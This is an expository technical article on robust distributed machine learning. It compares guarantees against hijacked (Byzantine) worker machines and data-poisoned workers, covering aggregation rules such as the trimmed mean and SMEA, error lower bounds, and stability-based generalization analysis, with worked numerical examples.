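# What distributed training can guarantee against compromised machines and against poisoned data

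## Who are the two adversaries, and what does a robustness guarantee say?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Developers use it when one machine cannot handle the data or the arithmetic, or when the data belong to people or institutions that will not share them. In either case, the model depends on machines and data that nobody can fully verify. A processor may return wrong numbers, or a supplier may deliver mislabelled records. Researchers in robust distributed learning study how much harm a limited number of bad contributors can do to the model, and which training methods keep that harm below a provable limit.

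A robustness guarantee depends on what the adversary is assumed to control. Much of the theory assumes the worst case, in which the adversary has taken over whole machines and can send anything in their name. A milder assumption is that the machines are honest and the adversary can tamper only with the data they compute on. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers consider the milder assumption more reasonable, which leaves the practical value of the worst-case theory in some doubt.

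### One round of training

A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The gradient of the loss is a vector that gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

A common way to share out the work is the parameter server, a central machine that holds the current parameters while n other machines, the workers, compute gradients. Training runs in rounds of four steps:

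1. Broadcast: the server sends the current parameters θₜ to every worker.
2. Local gradient: each worker computes the gradient of the loss at θₜ, either on all m of its data points or on a few that it picks at random.
3. Aggregation: the workers send their gradients g₁, …, gₙ back, and the server combines them into one vector F(g₁, …, gₙ). Ordinarily F is the average.
4. Update: the server sets θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γF(g₁, …, gₙ), where the learning rate γ fixes the length of the step.

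Industrial systems are more complicated than the theory, which assumes a single server and synchronous rounds. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) describes an industrial system in which the server is a group of machines and workers need not wait for one another. The theory also assumes that the server is trustworthy. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) makes this assumption and notes that standard replication techniques can guard against a server failure.

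### What each adversary controls

The stronger adversary is called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines a group of generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) explains that this broad definition is useful in practice because operators often cannot predict what a faulty machine will do, and a method that assumes nothing about the machine's behaviour does not require them to.

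Blanchard and colleagues applied the definition to gradient descent. Of the n workers at most f are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. The weaker adversary works through poisoned workers, which run the prescribed algorithm correctly on corrupted data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, set the two side by side in roughly these terms:

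| | Byzantine worker | Poisoned worker |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may change | Every message from the worker to the server | The worker's training data and nothing else |
| What the adversary may see | The algorithm and everything that passes between the honest workers and the server | The distributions from which the honest workers' data come |
| When the adversary must commit | Never; each message can depend on all that has happened so far | Once, before training starts |

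Byzantine behaviour can be accidental or malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication among its causes, and adds coordinated attacks where the workers are people's own phones and computers. Ordinary failures are common in large jobs. In a three-month log from one cluster at a large internet company, Li and colleagues found that 7.8% of jobs using about 100 machine-hours failed, compared with 24.7% of those using about 10,000. Most of the failed jobs had lost machines or had to give way to other jobs. A lost machine is easy to handle because the server can detect that it has stopped responding and enter a zero in its place. It is harder to handle a machine that keeps sending wrong numbers because its hardware is faulty or an intruder has hijacked it.

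Poisoning requires no access to any machine. If a hospital's archive had attached the wrong diagnoses to a year of scans, the hospital's computer would run the training code correctly and still move the model in the wrong direction. The same would happen at a company whose web crawler had collected pages that someone planted to poison the training data.

An adversary with full control of a machine can choose to run the prescribed algorithm on bad data, so every poisoning attack on f workers is also a possible Byzantine attack on f workers. A guarantee against f Byzantine workers therefore also covers f poisoned ones, and f Byzantine workers can force any damage that f poisoned workers can. Some Byzantine attacks cannot be carried out by poisoning, however, because poisoned workers can send only gradients that the loss function can produce from some data set, and an adversary who fixed the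 data in advance cannot react to what happens during training.

### One bad worker among five

A model with a single parameter shows the difference. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. A fifth, Byzantine worker sends −100. The mean of the five is −19.2, so the server takes a long step in the wrong direction.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines the messages by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector U. For the plain average of n messages, that worker sends nU minus the sum of the other messages. To bring the mean in the example to −5, the fifth worker sends −29. Tuning the weights does not help, because only a zero weight on the Byzantine worker would stop the attack, and that worker's identity is unknown.

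Now suppose that the fifth machine is honest but its data is poisoned, and that no admissible data point gives a gradient below −2. This holds, for example, for the loss ℓ(θ; z) = zθ, whose gradient is z, if all data lie between −2 and 2. The adversary can then make the machine send −2 at worst, so the mean falls only to 0.4. The step is too short but still in the right direction. This protection comes from the loss function and the range of the data. Under a squared-error loss with unbounded data, one poisoned point can produce an arbitrarily large gradient.

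The trimmed mean, a different aggregation rule analysed by Yin and colleagues, limits the damage in both cases. It drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With f = 1, the server drops −100 and 1.1, averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and gets about 0.97. Against the poisoned worker, it drops −2 and 1.1 and gets the same result. No message from the fifth worker can move the result outside the range from 0.967 to 1.033. The drawback is that the server also discards an honest gradient, and it would discard two if all five workers were honest.

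The definition has to allow collusion because some plausible replacements for the average fail when Byzantine workers cooperate. One such rule picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but fails against two. One sends a vector so remote that it moves the average of the whole group far from the honest vectors, and the other sends a vector at that average, which the rule then selects.

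### What the guarantee bounds

A useful guarantee has to bound the quality of the trained model, because resistance to outliers is worth little by itself. Yin and colleagues remark that a server which always outputs zero is immune to every attack but has learned nothing. Researchers measure quality by the loss over the honest workers only, because the adversary decides what the corrupted workers would contribute to an average over all n workers.

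Let H be the set of n − f honest workers. Write R(θ) for the average loss on fresh data from their distributions, and R̂(θ) for the average loss on the training data they actually hold. In the formulation of Boudou and colleagues, a training method withstands f corrupted workers at level ρ if the model θ̂ that it outputs satisfies

E[R(θ̂) − min R] ≤ ρ,

where min R is the lowest loss that any choice of parameters achieves and E averages over the random choices in training. In words: with at most f corrupted workers, the model's loss over honest data exceeds the best achievable loss by at most ρ. The bound has to hold for every set of f workers the adversary might corrupt and for everything the threat model permits them to do. It concerns average loss, and so puts no limit on the loss for any particular input.

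In general, ρ cannot be zero. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) gives the exact condition under which a method can find the honest minimum precisely despite f Byzantine workers. The workers' losses must be redundant enough that removing any f workers from a group of n − f does not change the group's minimum. Workers whose data come from one distribution meet this condition if each worker's loss is the expected loss over that distribution. With finite samples or different data sources, the condition usually fails and some error remains.

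The excess loss splits into two parts:

E[R(θ̂) − min R] ≤ E[R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] + E[R̂(θ̂) − min R̂].

The first term on the right is the generalization error, the gap between the model's loss on unseen data and its loss on the honest training data. The second is the optimization error, the amount by which the loss on the honest training data exceeds the lowest achievable there. The inequality holds because the lowest achievable loss on a finite sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest achievable on the whole population. Suppose a model has loss 0.42 on unseen data and 0.30 on the honest training data, where the lowest achievable loss is 0.25. Its generalization error is 0.12 and its optimization error is 0.05. Corrupted workers can increase either error, and a method that controls one may not control the other. Boudou and colleagues observe that earlier work dealt mainly with the optimization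 error. They bound the generalization error through uniform stability, which is the most that the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes.

For neural networks, even the optimization part can't be achieved in this form, because nobody can guarantee finding the lowest loss. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) instead guarantees a point where the gradient of the honest training loss is small. Training has levelled off at such a point, but the loss may not be low.

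### The condition on the aggregation rule

Proofs of such guarantees usually begin with a condition on a single aggregation step. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues introduced the one that much later work uses. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. The left side is the squared distance between the server's output and the mean of the group. The right side is κ times the variance within the group. The condition must hold for every group of n − f because any of them might be the honest one. If the honest workers agree closely, the output has to lie close to their mean; if they are spread out, the rule has more room for error.

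In the example, the honest gradients have variance 0.005. The trimmed mean differs from their average by 0.033, and the square of that error is about 0.22 times the variance. The plain mean is off by 20.2, whose square is more than 80,000 times the variance. A larger false message can raise this ratio without limit, so no finite κ works for averaging.

No rule can reduce κ to zero when f is positive, because an honest worker with unusual data can look exactly like a compromised one. Suppose four of five workers send 0 and the fifth sends 1. If the four that send 0 are the honest ones, their variance is 0 and the condition requires an output of 0. But the honest workers could instead be three that send 0 and the one that sends 1. Their mean is then 1/4 and their variance 3/16, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 1/16, which is one third of the variance. κ must therefore be at least 1/3.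 Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove the general bound, κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

The trimmed mean matches this limit up to constant factors as long as f stays well below n/2, but the coordinate-wise median does not, since its κ stays near 1 even when only one worker in a thousand is corrupt. Boudou and colleagues use a stricter version of the condition, which replaces the total variance with the variance in the direction where it is largest. They study a rule suited to this version, called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA).

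### Why half is the limit

As f approaches n/2, f/(n − 2f) grows without bound. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya give a direct argument that no error bound is possible once f reaches n/2, at least for deterministic methods. Take two workers, one of them corrupt, and suppose that some method always lands within a distance ε of the honest worker's minimum. Worker 1 has its minimum at x₁. Worker 2 behaves exactly like an honest worker whose loss has the same shape but whose minimum is at x₂, slightly more than 2ε away. The server receives the same messages whichever worker is honest, so it gives the same output. That output would have to lie within ε of both x₁ and x₂, which is impossible because they are more than 2ε apart. Since ε was arbitrary, no such bound exists. The argument extends to any n with f ≥ n/2.

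In this proof, worker 2 sends only what an honest worker with different data would send. The argument therefore also applies to poisoning, to the extent that the permitted range of data lets the adversary move the false minimum.

One half is also the best case for the fraction of Byzantine workers that training can tolerate. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that this fraction drops to 1/(2 + B²) when the disagreement among honest gradients can grow with the size of their average, at a rate B. When they trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with each worker holding examples of only one digit, four well-known aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean, all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. The tolerable fraction also falls without a trustworthy server. Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who can exchange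 only ordinary messages need more than two thirds of their number to be loyal.

### Who holds the data

Two arrangements of the data recur in this field, and the defenses available differ between them. In the first, federated learning, each worker holds its own data. *RSA* (2018) describes this as keeping training data on the owners' devices instead of in the datacenter. The server receives only gradients, so it cannot check a suspicious gradient against the data behind it. The workers' data also tend to differ, which makes an honest outlier harder to distinguish from an attack.

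In the other arrangement, the server's operator owns the data and distributes them to the machines. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) work in this setting in *DRACO*. They define an adversarial machine as one that does not return the prescribed gradient for the samples allocated to it, a definition that depends on the server allocating the data. Because the server knows the allocation, it can give the same samples to several machines and compare the gradients they return. *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2021) notes that a defence that needs several workers to hold overlapping data does not fit federated learning.

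Comparing answers exposes a faulty machine but not a contaminated source, since honest machines all compute the same gradient from the same bad data. The way data is distributed can also change how many workers an attack affects. Suppose a bad supplier provides 1% of the examples and the operator shuffles everything across 100 workers. Each worker then holds about 1% bad data, so none is entirely clean, and a bound for f corrupted workers out of n no longer applies. If the supplier had instead taken part as a worker with its own data, the same examples would have poisoned one worker and left the other 99 clean.

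## Does a hijacked machine do more damage than poisoned data to how well the model fits its training data?

In the worst case, a hijacked machine does damage of the same order as poisoned data, provided that the server uses a suitable robust aggregation rule. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that an adversary who only poisons the data of f workers can force a certain optimization error on every training method. They then gave a method that keeps the error to the same order even when the f workers are fully hijacked (Byzantine). Byzantine workers can imitate poisoned ones, so their worst case is at least as bad, but the second result shows that it is worse by at most a constant factor.

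The result compares the best guarantees available against each adversary, so the two can still do different amounts of damage to a given system. Under plain averaging, a Byzantine worker can do unlimited harm where a poisoned one cannot, as the example of the five workers showed. For an operator who fears only bad data, using a defence designed for hijacked machines raises the guaranteed training error only slightly.

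### The assumptions

The proof needs four conditions on the honest workers' losses:

- Smoothness: the gradient changes gradually. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes it by at most L·d, for some constant L.
- The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition: the loss is steep wherever it is far above its minimum. Formally, ‖∇R̂(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(R̂(θ) − min R̂) for some μ > 0.
- Limited gradient noise: the gradients on single data points within one honest worker have variance at most σ².
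- Limited heterogeneity: the squared distance between an honest worker's average gradient and the average over all honest workers is at most ζ², taking the mean over the honest workers.

The last two limits must hold at every θ. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a method that follows the slope cannot stop at a poor solution. Bowl-shaped losses such as least squares satisfy it, as do some less regular ones, but neural networks in general do not. The ratio K = L/μ is the condition number. A large K means the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent even without an adversary.

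### What poisoning alone can force

Under these conditions, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an optimization error below the order of

(f/n) · ζ²/μ

when the adversary may poison the data of f workers. More rounds of training do not lower this floor. It rises with the fraction of poisoned workers and with the disagreement among the honest ones, and it vanishes if the honest workers' average gradients are all the same.

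The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. In an example with μ = ζ = 1, there are ten workers, two of them poisoned. The model has one parameter θ, and its loss on a data point x is (θ − x)²/4. Every data point is 0 on eight of the workers and 4 on the other two.

In the first run, the adversary has poisoned the two workers that hold 4. All eight honest workers hold 0, so the best parameter is 0 and the optimization error of an output θ is θ²/4. In the second run, the adversary has instead poisoned two of the workers that hold 0. The honest workers are now the six others that hold 0 and the two that hold 4. Their mean is 1, so the best parameter is 1 and the optimization error is (θ − 1)²/4.

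All ten workers follow the algorithm in both runs, and each holds the same data in both. The server therefore receives the same messages and cannot tell the runs apart. Outputting θ = 1/2 gives an error of 1/16 in each run, and any other output does worse in one of them. Randomizing the output does not help, because the two errors add up to at least 1/8 for every θ, so their expected values do too.

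The limit on heterogeneity determines how far out the adversary can place the false data. Each worker's gradient is (θ − x)/2. In the second run, the honest gradients have a variance of 3/4, which is within the permitted ζ² = 1. If the two outlying workers held 400 instead, the variance would be far above 1 and the second run would violate the assumptions. An algorithm could then safely treat the outliers as poisoned.

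For general n and f, the same construction gives a floor of (f/(n − f)) · ζ²/(4μ), which is 1/16 in this example. This loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ/2 instead of μ. Rescaling the loss to make the constant μ halves the floor but doesn't change its order.

Poisoning also slows training down. To bring the remaining part of the error down to ε, a method needs at least on the order of

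((f + 1)/n) · σ²/(με)

rounds. With no corrupted workers, this is the usual cost of noisy gradients, which falls in proportion to the number of workers because the server averages their noise. With corrupted workers, part of the cost depends on the fraction f/n, and adding machines does not reduce it if the same fraction of the new ones is bad. For ten workers with σ² = μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10 rounds when f = 0 and 30 when f = 2, leaving constants aside.

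### A method that holds Byzantine workers to the same order

The matching algorithm makes two changes to ordinary distributed training. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, in place of its latest gradient. The server then combines the messages with the trimmed mean. In each round:

1. The server broadcasts θₜ.
2. Each honest worker i draws a random data point and computes the gradient gᵢ on it.
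3. The worker updates its momentum, replacing the old value mᵢ with βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ, where β is slightly below 1, and sends the result.
4. The server computes the trimmed mean of the messages and takes a step against it.

Byzantine workers send whatever they like in step 3.

The trimmed mean alone is not enough when gradients are noisy. It limits the influence of corrupted messages only relative to the spread of the honest ones, and noise widens that spread. Corrupted workers can send messages within the spread that push in the same direction every round, so their effect accumulates while the honest workers' noise cancels out. Momentum narrows the spread. If the parameters barely move, it multiplies the variance of a worker's noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 for β = 0.9. A β closer to 1 reduces the noise further but makes the server rely more on gradients computed at earlier parameters.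 Momentum cannot remove lasting differences between the workers' data, and those differences cause the remaining error.

After T rounds, the bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues on the optimization error has three terms, which take the following form once constants are left out:

starting error + c(K) · ((f + 1)/n) · σ²/(μT) + (f/n) · ζ²/μ.

The first term is the error remaining from the initial parameters, and it soon becomes much smaller than the second. The second term comes from gradient noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/T, with a factor c(K) that grows with the condition number. Setting this term equal to ε and solving for T gives the same number of rounds as the lower bound, apart from c(K). The third term does not depend on T and has the same order as the floor that poisoning alone can force.

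A simplified calculation shows where the third term comes from. Suppose that the honest workers send exact gradients with average g, and that the server's combined vector is g + e, where e is the error that the corrupted workers cause. With a learning rate of 1/L, smoothness implies

R̂(θₜ₊₁) ≤ R̂(θₜ) − ‖g‖²/(2L) + ‖e‖²/(2L).

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition guarantees that ‖g‖² is at least 2μ times the current optimization error, so each round multiplies that error by at most 1 − μ/L and then adds at most ‖e‖²/(2L). The trimmed mean satisfies the robustness condition from the previous section, so ‖e‖² ≤ κζ². Over many rounds, the optimization error therefore settles at or below κζ²/(2μ), where κ is of order f/n as long as f stays well below n/2.

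In each coordinate, the server drops the f largest and the f smallest values. At most f values are corrupted, so a corrupted value that exceeds every honest value must be among the f largest, and the server drops it. The same holds at the lower end. Every remaining value therefore lies within the range of the honest values. This is true whether the adversary computed the corrupted values from false data, copied them from another worker or made them up.

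Adapting to the course of training also helps the adversary by at most a constant factor. A Byzantine worker can watch the honest messages and try to steer θ towards a region that suits it, but the limits σ² and ζ² on the spread of the honest gradients hold at every θ.

In the ten-worker example, the two adversaries do equal damage. In the second run, the trimmed mean discards both honest workers that hold 4, along with two workers that hold 0, and training converges to θ = 0, where the error is 1/4. If the two poisoned workers were Byzantine instead, they could send enormous positive gradients in every round. The server would drop those gradients and the ones from the workers that hold 4, and training would again converge to 0. No other messages would do more damage with these honest data, because the server always averages six values that lie between the smallest and largest honest values.

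### How closely the bounds match

The two bounds agree in how they depend on f/n, ζ² and σ². Their constants are far apart. The explicit version of the upper bound contains factors of 108 and 4,374, and its final term is (9λ/2) · ζ²/μ, where λ is the robustness coefficient of the trimmed mean. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, give this coefficient as

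(6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

For ten workers with two corrupted, it is 8/3, eight times the lowest value possible for any rule. In the example, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant is 1/2, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 24. The trimmed mean reaches an error of 1/4 on those data, and no method can guarantee less than 1/16. The theorems alone therefore do not rule out hijacked machines doing several hundred times more damage than poisoned data. The example suggests that much of this gap comes from the proof technique, but one example is not enough to establish this.

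The gap widens as f approaches n/2. Farhadkhani and colleagues require n ≥ (2 + ν)f for some fixed ν > 0 to obtain matching rates. With 45% of the workers corrupted, the coefficient of the trimmed mean rises to about 149, while the lowest possible value is 4.5. The lower bound from the two-run argument hardly grows in this range, because f/(n − f) never exceeds 1. The comparison between the adversaries is therefore largely unresolved when close to half the workers are corrupted.

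The bounds also differ because the condition number K appears only in the upper one, so the rates agree only when K stays below a fixed constant. Farhadkhani and colleagues offer only a conjecture about whether the dependence on K is unavoidable. Later work on Byzantine workers by Shi and colleagues left a similar gap for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a minimum rate in every direction. With error measured by the size of the gradient, their algorithm's error floor exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √K, and the part of its complexity caused by corrupted workers exceeds the lower bound by a factor of K^(3/2). For general non-convex losses, their upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. However, their lower bounds assume the least favourable rule that satisfies the robustness condition, so a particular rule might do better.

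The assumption that ζ² limits disagreement at every θ is strong. In linear regression, if the inputs on one worker vary more widely than those on another, the difference between the two workers' gradients grows without limit as θ moves away from the optimum. The proof does not cover this case, in which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues found that training tolerates fewer than half of the workers being Byzantine.

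The theorem also assumes that honest workers draw an independent sample in every round. A worker with a fixed file of data can satisfy this by sampling from the file at random with replacement, but the bound then applies to the loss on the files, and ζ² includes differences that arise by chance. Two workers with m points each from the same source have slightly different average gradients, with a variance of about σ²/m, so some floor remains even when the data sources are identical.

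Because the bound is on average loss, it covers only untargeted attacks, which aim to raise that average. The comparison also covers only the case where an attacker can corrupt all of the data held by f workers. The same paper separately analyzes poison spread thinly across every worker's data.

### When every worker draws from the same source

Earlier work had dealt mostly with workers whose data come from one distribution. If these workers draw fresh samples in every round, ζ = 0 and the floor disappears. Either adversary can then delay training but not prevent it from reaching the optimum.

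Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, determined the length of this delay. Their server keeps a running sum of the gradients that each worker has sent and permanently excludes any worker whose sum strays too far from the majority. An honest worker's noise partly cancels over time, while a worker that keeps pushing in one direction stands out. Some Byzantine workers may escape exclusion, but only by staying so close to the majority that they have little effect. For strongly convex losses, the number of rounds needed to reach error ε is of order

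L/μ + V²/(nμε) + (f/n)² · V²/(με),

up to logarithmic factors, where V is the largest distance between the gradient on a single data point and the true gradient. The last term is the price of tolerating corrupted workers.

Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the last two terms. They stated this for Byzantine machines, but the corrupted machines in their proof only supply samples from a different distribution and otherwise behave like honest ones, so the proof also applies to poisoning. For identical data, the 2018 results therefore already implied that the two adversaries do damage of the same order of magnitude. The condition number K = L/μ also matters less in this setting, since it appears only as a separate term and does not multiply the noise term.

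The damage here grows with (f/n)², compared with f/n in the result of Farhadkhani and colleagues. With 5% of the workers corrupted, these factors are 0.0025 and 0.05. The difference comes from the assumptions about honest noise. If every honest gradient lies within V of the true gradient, an honest worker's average over many rounds must lie very close to it, and a corrupted worker has to stay equally close to avoid detection. If only the variance is limited, a few honest workers can be far from the rest by chance, and corrupted workers can look like them. The stricter assumption also makes large clusters more useful. In the formula of Alistarh and colleagues, adding workers speeds up training until there are about (n/f)² of them, which is 400 at 5% corruption. Under the weaker assumption, most of the benefit ends at about 20 workers.

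The same distinction affects the floor when workers hold different data. In the two-run example, the outlying workers can be far from the others because ζ² limits only the average squared distance. Murata, Niwa and colleagues instead bound every honest worker's distance from the average by a constant ζmax. For non-convex losses they obtain an error of order (f/n)² · ζmax², which is smaller than a bound of order (f/n) · ζ² when f/n is below (ζ/ζmax)². With 1% of the workers corrupted, this holds if the most unusual honest worker is less than ten times as far from the average as a typical one. The f/n rate in the main result therefore depends on how one measures heterogeneity as well as on the adversary's power.

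Yin and colleagues examined the case where each worker holds a fixed set of m points from the common source. They measured the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones for the whole population, so their error includes the effect of having limited data. For strongly convex losses, gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches a distance of order

(f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm),

up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. Alistarh and colleagues point out that the proof uses essentially the same construction as their own. More rounds do not help once training has reached this level, but more data per worker does. The coordinate-wise median has an additional error of order 1/m, which matters when each worker holds few points. In return, it needs milder assumptions about extreme gradients and does not require the operator to know how many workers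 are corrupt.

In the main experiments of Yin and colleagues, the machines called Byzantine actually had poisoned data. The researchers replaced every handwritten-digit label y on those machines with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and the machines then computed their gradients correctly. With 5% of the machines corrupted, the accuracy of a classifier trained by plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while using the median instead gave 87.2%. The experiments show that a rule designed for Byzantine workers also resists poisoned labels, but they do not test machines that choose their messages freely. They also measure accuracy on unseen images, where Boudou and colleagues found that the two adversaries are no longer equally damaging.

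## Does a hijacked machine do more damage on unseen data?

Yes, although the proof covers a narrow setting. Boudou and colleagues proved that Byzantine workers can widen the gap between a model's loss on unseen data and its loss on the honest training data more than the same number of poisoned workers can. The first version of this work, *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), had only an upper bound on the harm from Byzantine workers and a simulation suggesting that the bound was realistic. The 2026 version adds a proof that Byzantine workers can do this extra harm once they make up at least a third of all workers.

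### How stability limits the generalization error

The analysis measures how much the trained model depends on any single honest example. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any collection of honest data changes the trained model's expected loss on any data point z by at most ε. A method that memorizes its examples fails this test, because replacing an example greatly changes the loss on that example.

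If a method is ε-uniformly stable, its expected generalization error is at most ε. The proof compares two models. The first is trained on a data set that contains an example z, and the second on the same data set with z replaced by a fresh example z′ from the same source. The first model's loss on z′ is a loss on unseen data. The second model's loss on z′ is a loss on training data, and on average it equals the first model's loss on z, because z and z′ have the same distribution. Stability means that the two models' losses on z′ differ by at most ε. Averaging over all honest examples gives the result.

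When some workers are corrupted, the definition still changes only one honest example between the two training runs. Poisoned workers hold the same false data in both runs because the adversary chose those data before training, but Byzantine workers can detect the new example and behave differently in the two runs.

### The bounds for SMEA

Most of the results concern smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of n − f workers, the server computes the covariance matrix of the group's gradients and finds its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction where the gradients differ most. It then averages the gradients of the group with the smallest such eigenvalue. In a model with one parameter, that is the group with the smallest variance. The search takes a lot of computation, since even 15 workers with five corrupted give 3,003 groups.

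Suppose that the loss on every admissible data point is convex and L-smooth, and that its gradient never has a length greater than C. Each worker holds m examples, and training runs for T rounds with learning rate γ ≤ 2/L. Boudou and colleagues proved that SMEA is then uniformly stable with

ε = 2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)) under poisoning, and

ε = 2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)) under Byzantine workers,

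where κ is the robustness coefficient of the rule. The term with m is the instability that exists without any adversary, and it shrinks as honest workers collect more data. The terms f/(n − f) and √κ are the instability that the adversary adds, and more data does not reduce them.

The poisoning bound is tight up to a constant factor, because there are data sets on which poisoned workers cause instability of this order. Byzantine workers can cause added instability of at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) when f ≥ n/3. For 15 workers, leaving out constant factors and the common factor γC²T, the formulas give:

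| Corrupted workers | Poisoning: f/(n − f) | Byzantine, at least: √(f/(n − 2f)) | Byzantine, at most: √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 2.6 | 15.0 |

The last column uses the best proven value of κ for SMEA, 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)². With seven corrupted workers, the upper bound for Byzantine workers is almost six times the lower bound, so the theory determines the size of the harm only roughly. If a rule reached the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the last two columns would match.

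### Why poisoned workers can add only so much instability

A poisoned worker computes true gradients of the loss function, but on false data. The proof uses this to compare the two runs, whose parameters are θ and θ′. In each run the server averages n − f gradients. Any two groups of n − f workers share at least n − 2f members, so each group has at most f members that the other lacks.

The workers in both groups cannot drive the runs apart. A convex, smooth loss has a property called co-coercivity:

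⟨∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ (1/L) · ‖∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′)‖².

It implies that after one gradient step from each point, the squared distance between them is at most

‖θ − θ′‖² − γ(2/L − γ) · ‖∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′)‖²,

which is no more than the distance before the step when γ ≤ 2/L. The argument applies to poisoned workers as well as honest ones, because a poisoned worker uses the same data in both runs.

Only the workers outside the common group and the replaced example can increase the distance between the parameters. At most 2f workers are outside the group, each with a gradient of norm at most C, and the server divides their sum by n − f. They therefore add at most 2γCf/(n − f) per round, and the replaced example adds at most 2γC/((n − f)m). Summing over T rounds bounds the final distance. The loss changes by at most C times that distance, which gives the poisoning bound.

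In a small case, 15 workers hold one example each, five of the examples are poisoned, and the loss is zθ with z between −1 and 1, so each worker's gradient is its z. Five workers hold −1, five hold 0 and five hold 0.9. The server averages the ten gradients with the smallest variance. The zeros and the 0.9s have a variance of about 0.20, and the zeros and the −1s have a variance of 0.25, so the server averages the zeros and the 0.9s and gets 0.45. If one of the zeros is replaced with −1, the six −1s and the four remaining zeros have the smallest variance, 0.24, and the average becomes −0.6. Changing one example has moved the average by 1.05. It would have moved by only 0.1 if the server had averaged a fixed group of ten workers that included the changed one. The proof limits the movement to 1.2 for any poisoning.

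The average jumps because a small change can make SMEA select different workers. SMEA's output is therefore not co-coercive, even though each gradient is. The trimmed mean also does not preserve co-coercivity in general, but it does when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each parameter. Plain averaging always preserves it but does not protect against outliers. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether any robust rule can preserve co-coercivity. Such a rule would remove the source of the extra instability under poisoning.

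### How Byzantine workers exceed that limit

A Byzantine worker's messages in the two runs may be unrelated, so the proof can't compare them directly. It instead compares the server's output with the honest average in each run. The robustness condition limits the squared distance between these two to κ times the honest variance, which is at most C², so the distance is at most √κ · C. Updating with the honest averages would move the runs apart only through the replaced example. The errors in the two runs therefore add at most 2γ√κ · C to the distance between the runs per round.

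For the lower bound, Boudou and colleagues divided the honest workers into two opposing halves. In the 15-worker example, suppose five honest workers hold 1 and five hold −1, so their average is 0. The five Byzantine workers all send 2. Together with the workers that hold 1, they form a group with variance 0.25, while the ten honest workers have variance 1. The server selects the group with the Byzantine workers and gets an average of 1.5, larger than any gradient that honest or poisoned data could produce.

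If one of the honest 1s is replaced with 0, the Byzantine workers detect the change and send an enormous number instead. The server discards it, averages the ten honest workers and gets −0.1. Changing one honest example therefore changes the average by 1.6, which is more than the maximum of 1.2 under poisoning. The server would select the Byzantine workers at any value below 3, so sending a value just below 3 instead of 2 before the replacement would raise the change to almost 2.1.

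The attack depends on two abilities that workers with poisoned data lack: sending gradients longer than C and reacting to honest data during training. Boudou and colleagues suggest capping the length of the server's update, which would reduce 1.5 to 1 in this example, but they have not analysed how a cap affects stability in general. Cryptographic proofs that a worker computed its gradient correctly on data fixed in advance would remove both abilities, so the adversary could only poison data.

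The Byzantine model assumes that a compromised worker can observe everything. Farhadkhani and colleagues report the objection that a real worker has very limited local information. But hiding the honest messages would not completely prevent a compromised worker from reacting to the replaced example, because the server broadcasts new parameters every round, and those also depend on that example.

The lower bound also holds when each worker picks one random example per round, provided that the number of rounds is at least proportional to m. In this case, the Byzantine workers have to wait until the honest worker picks the replaced example.

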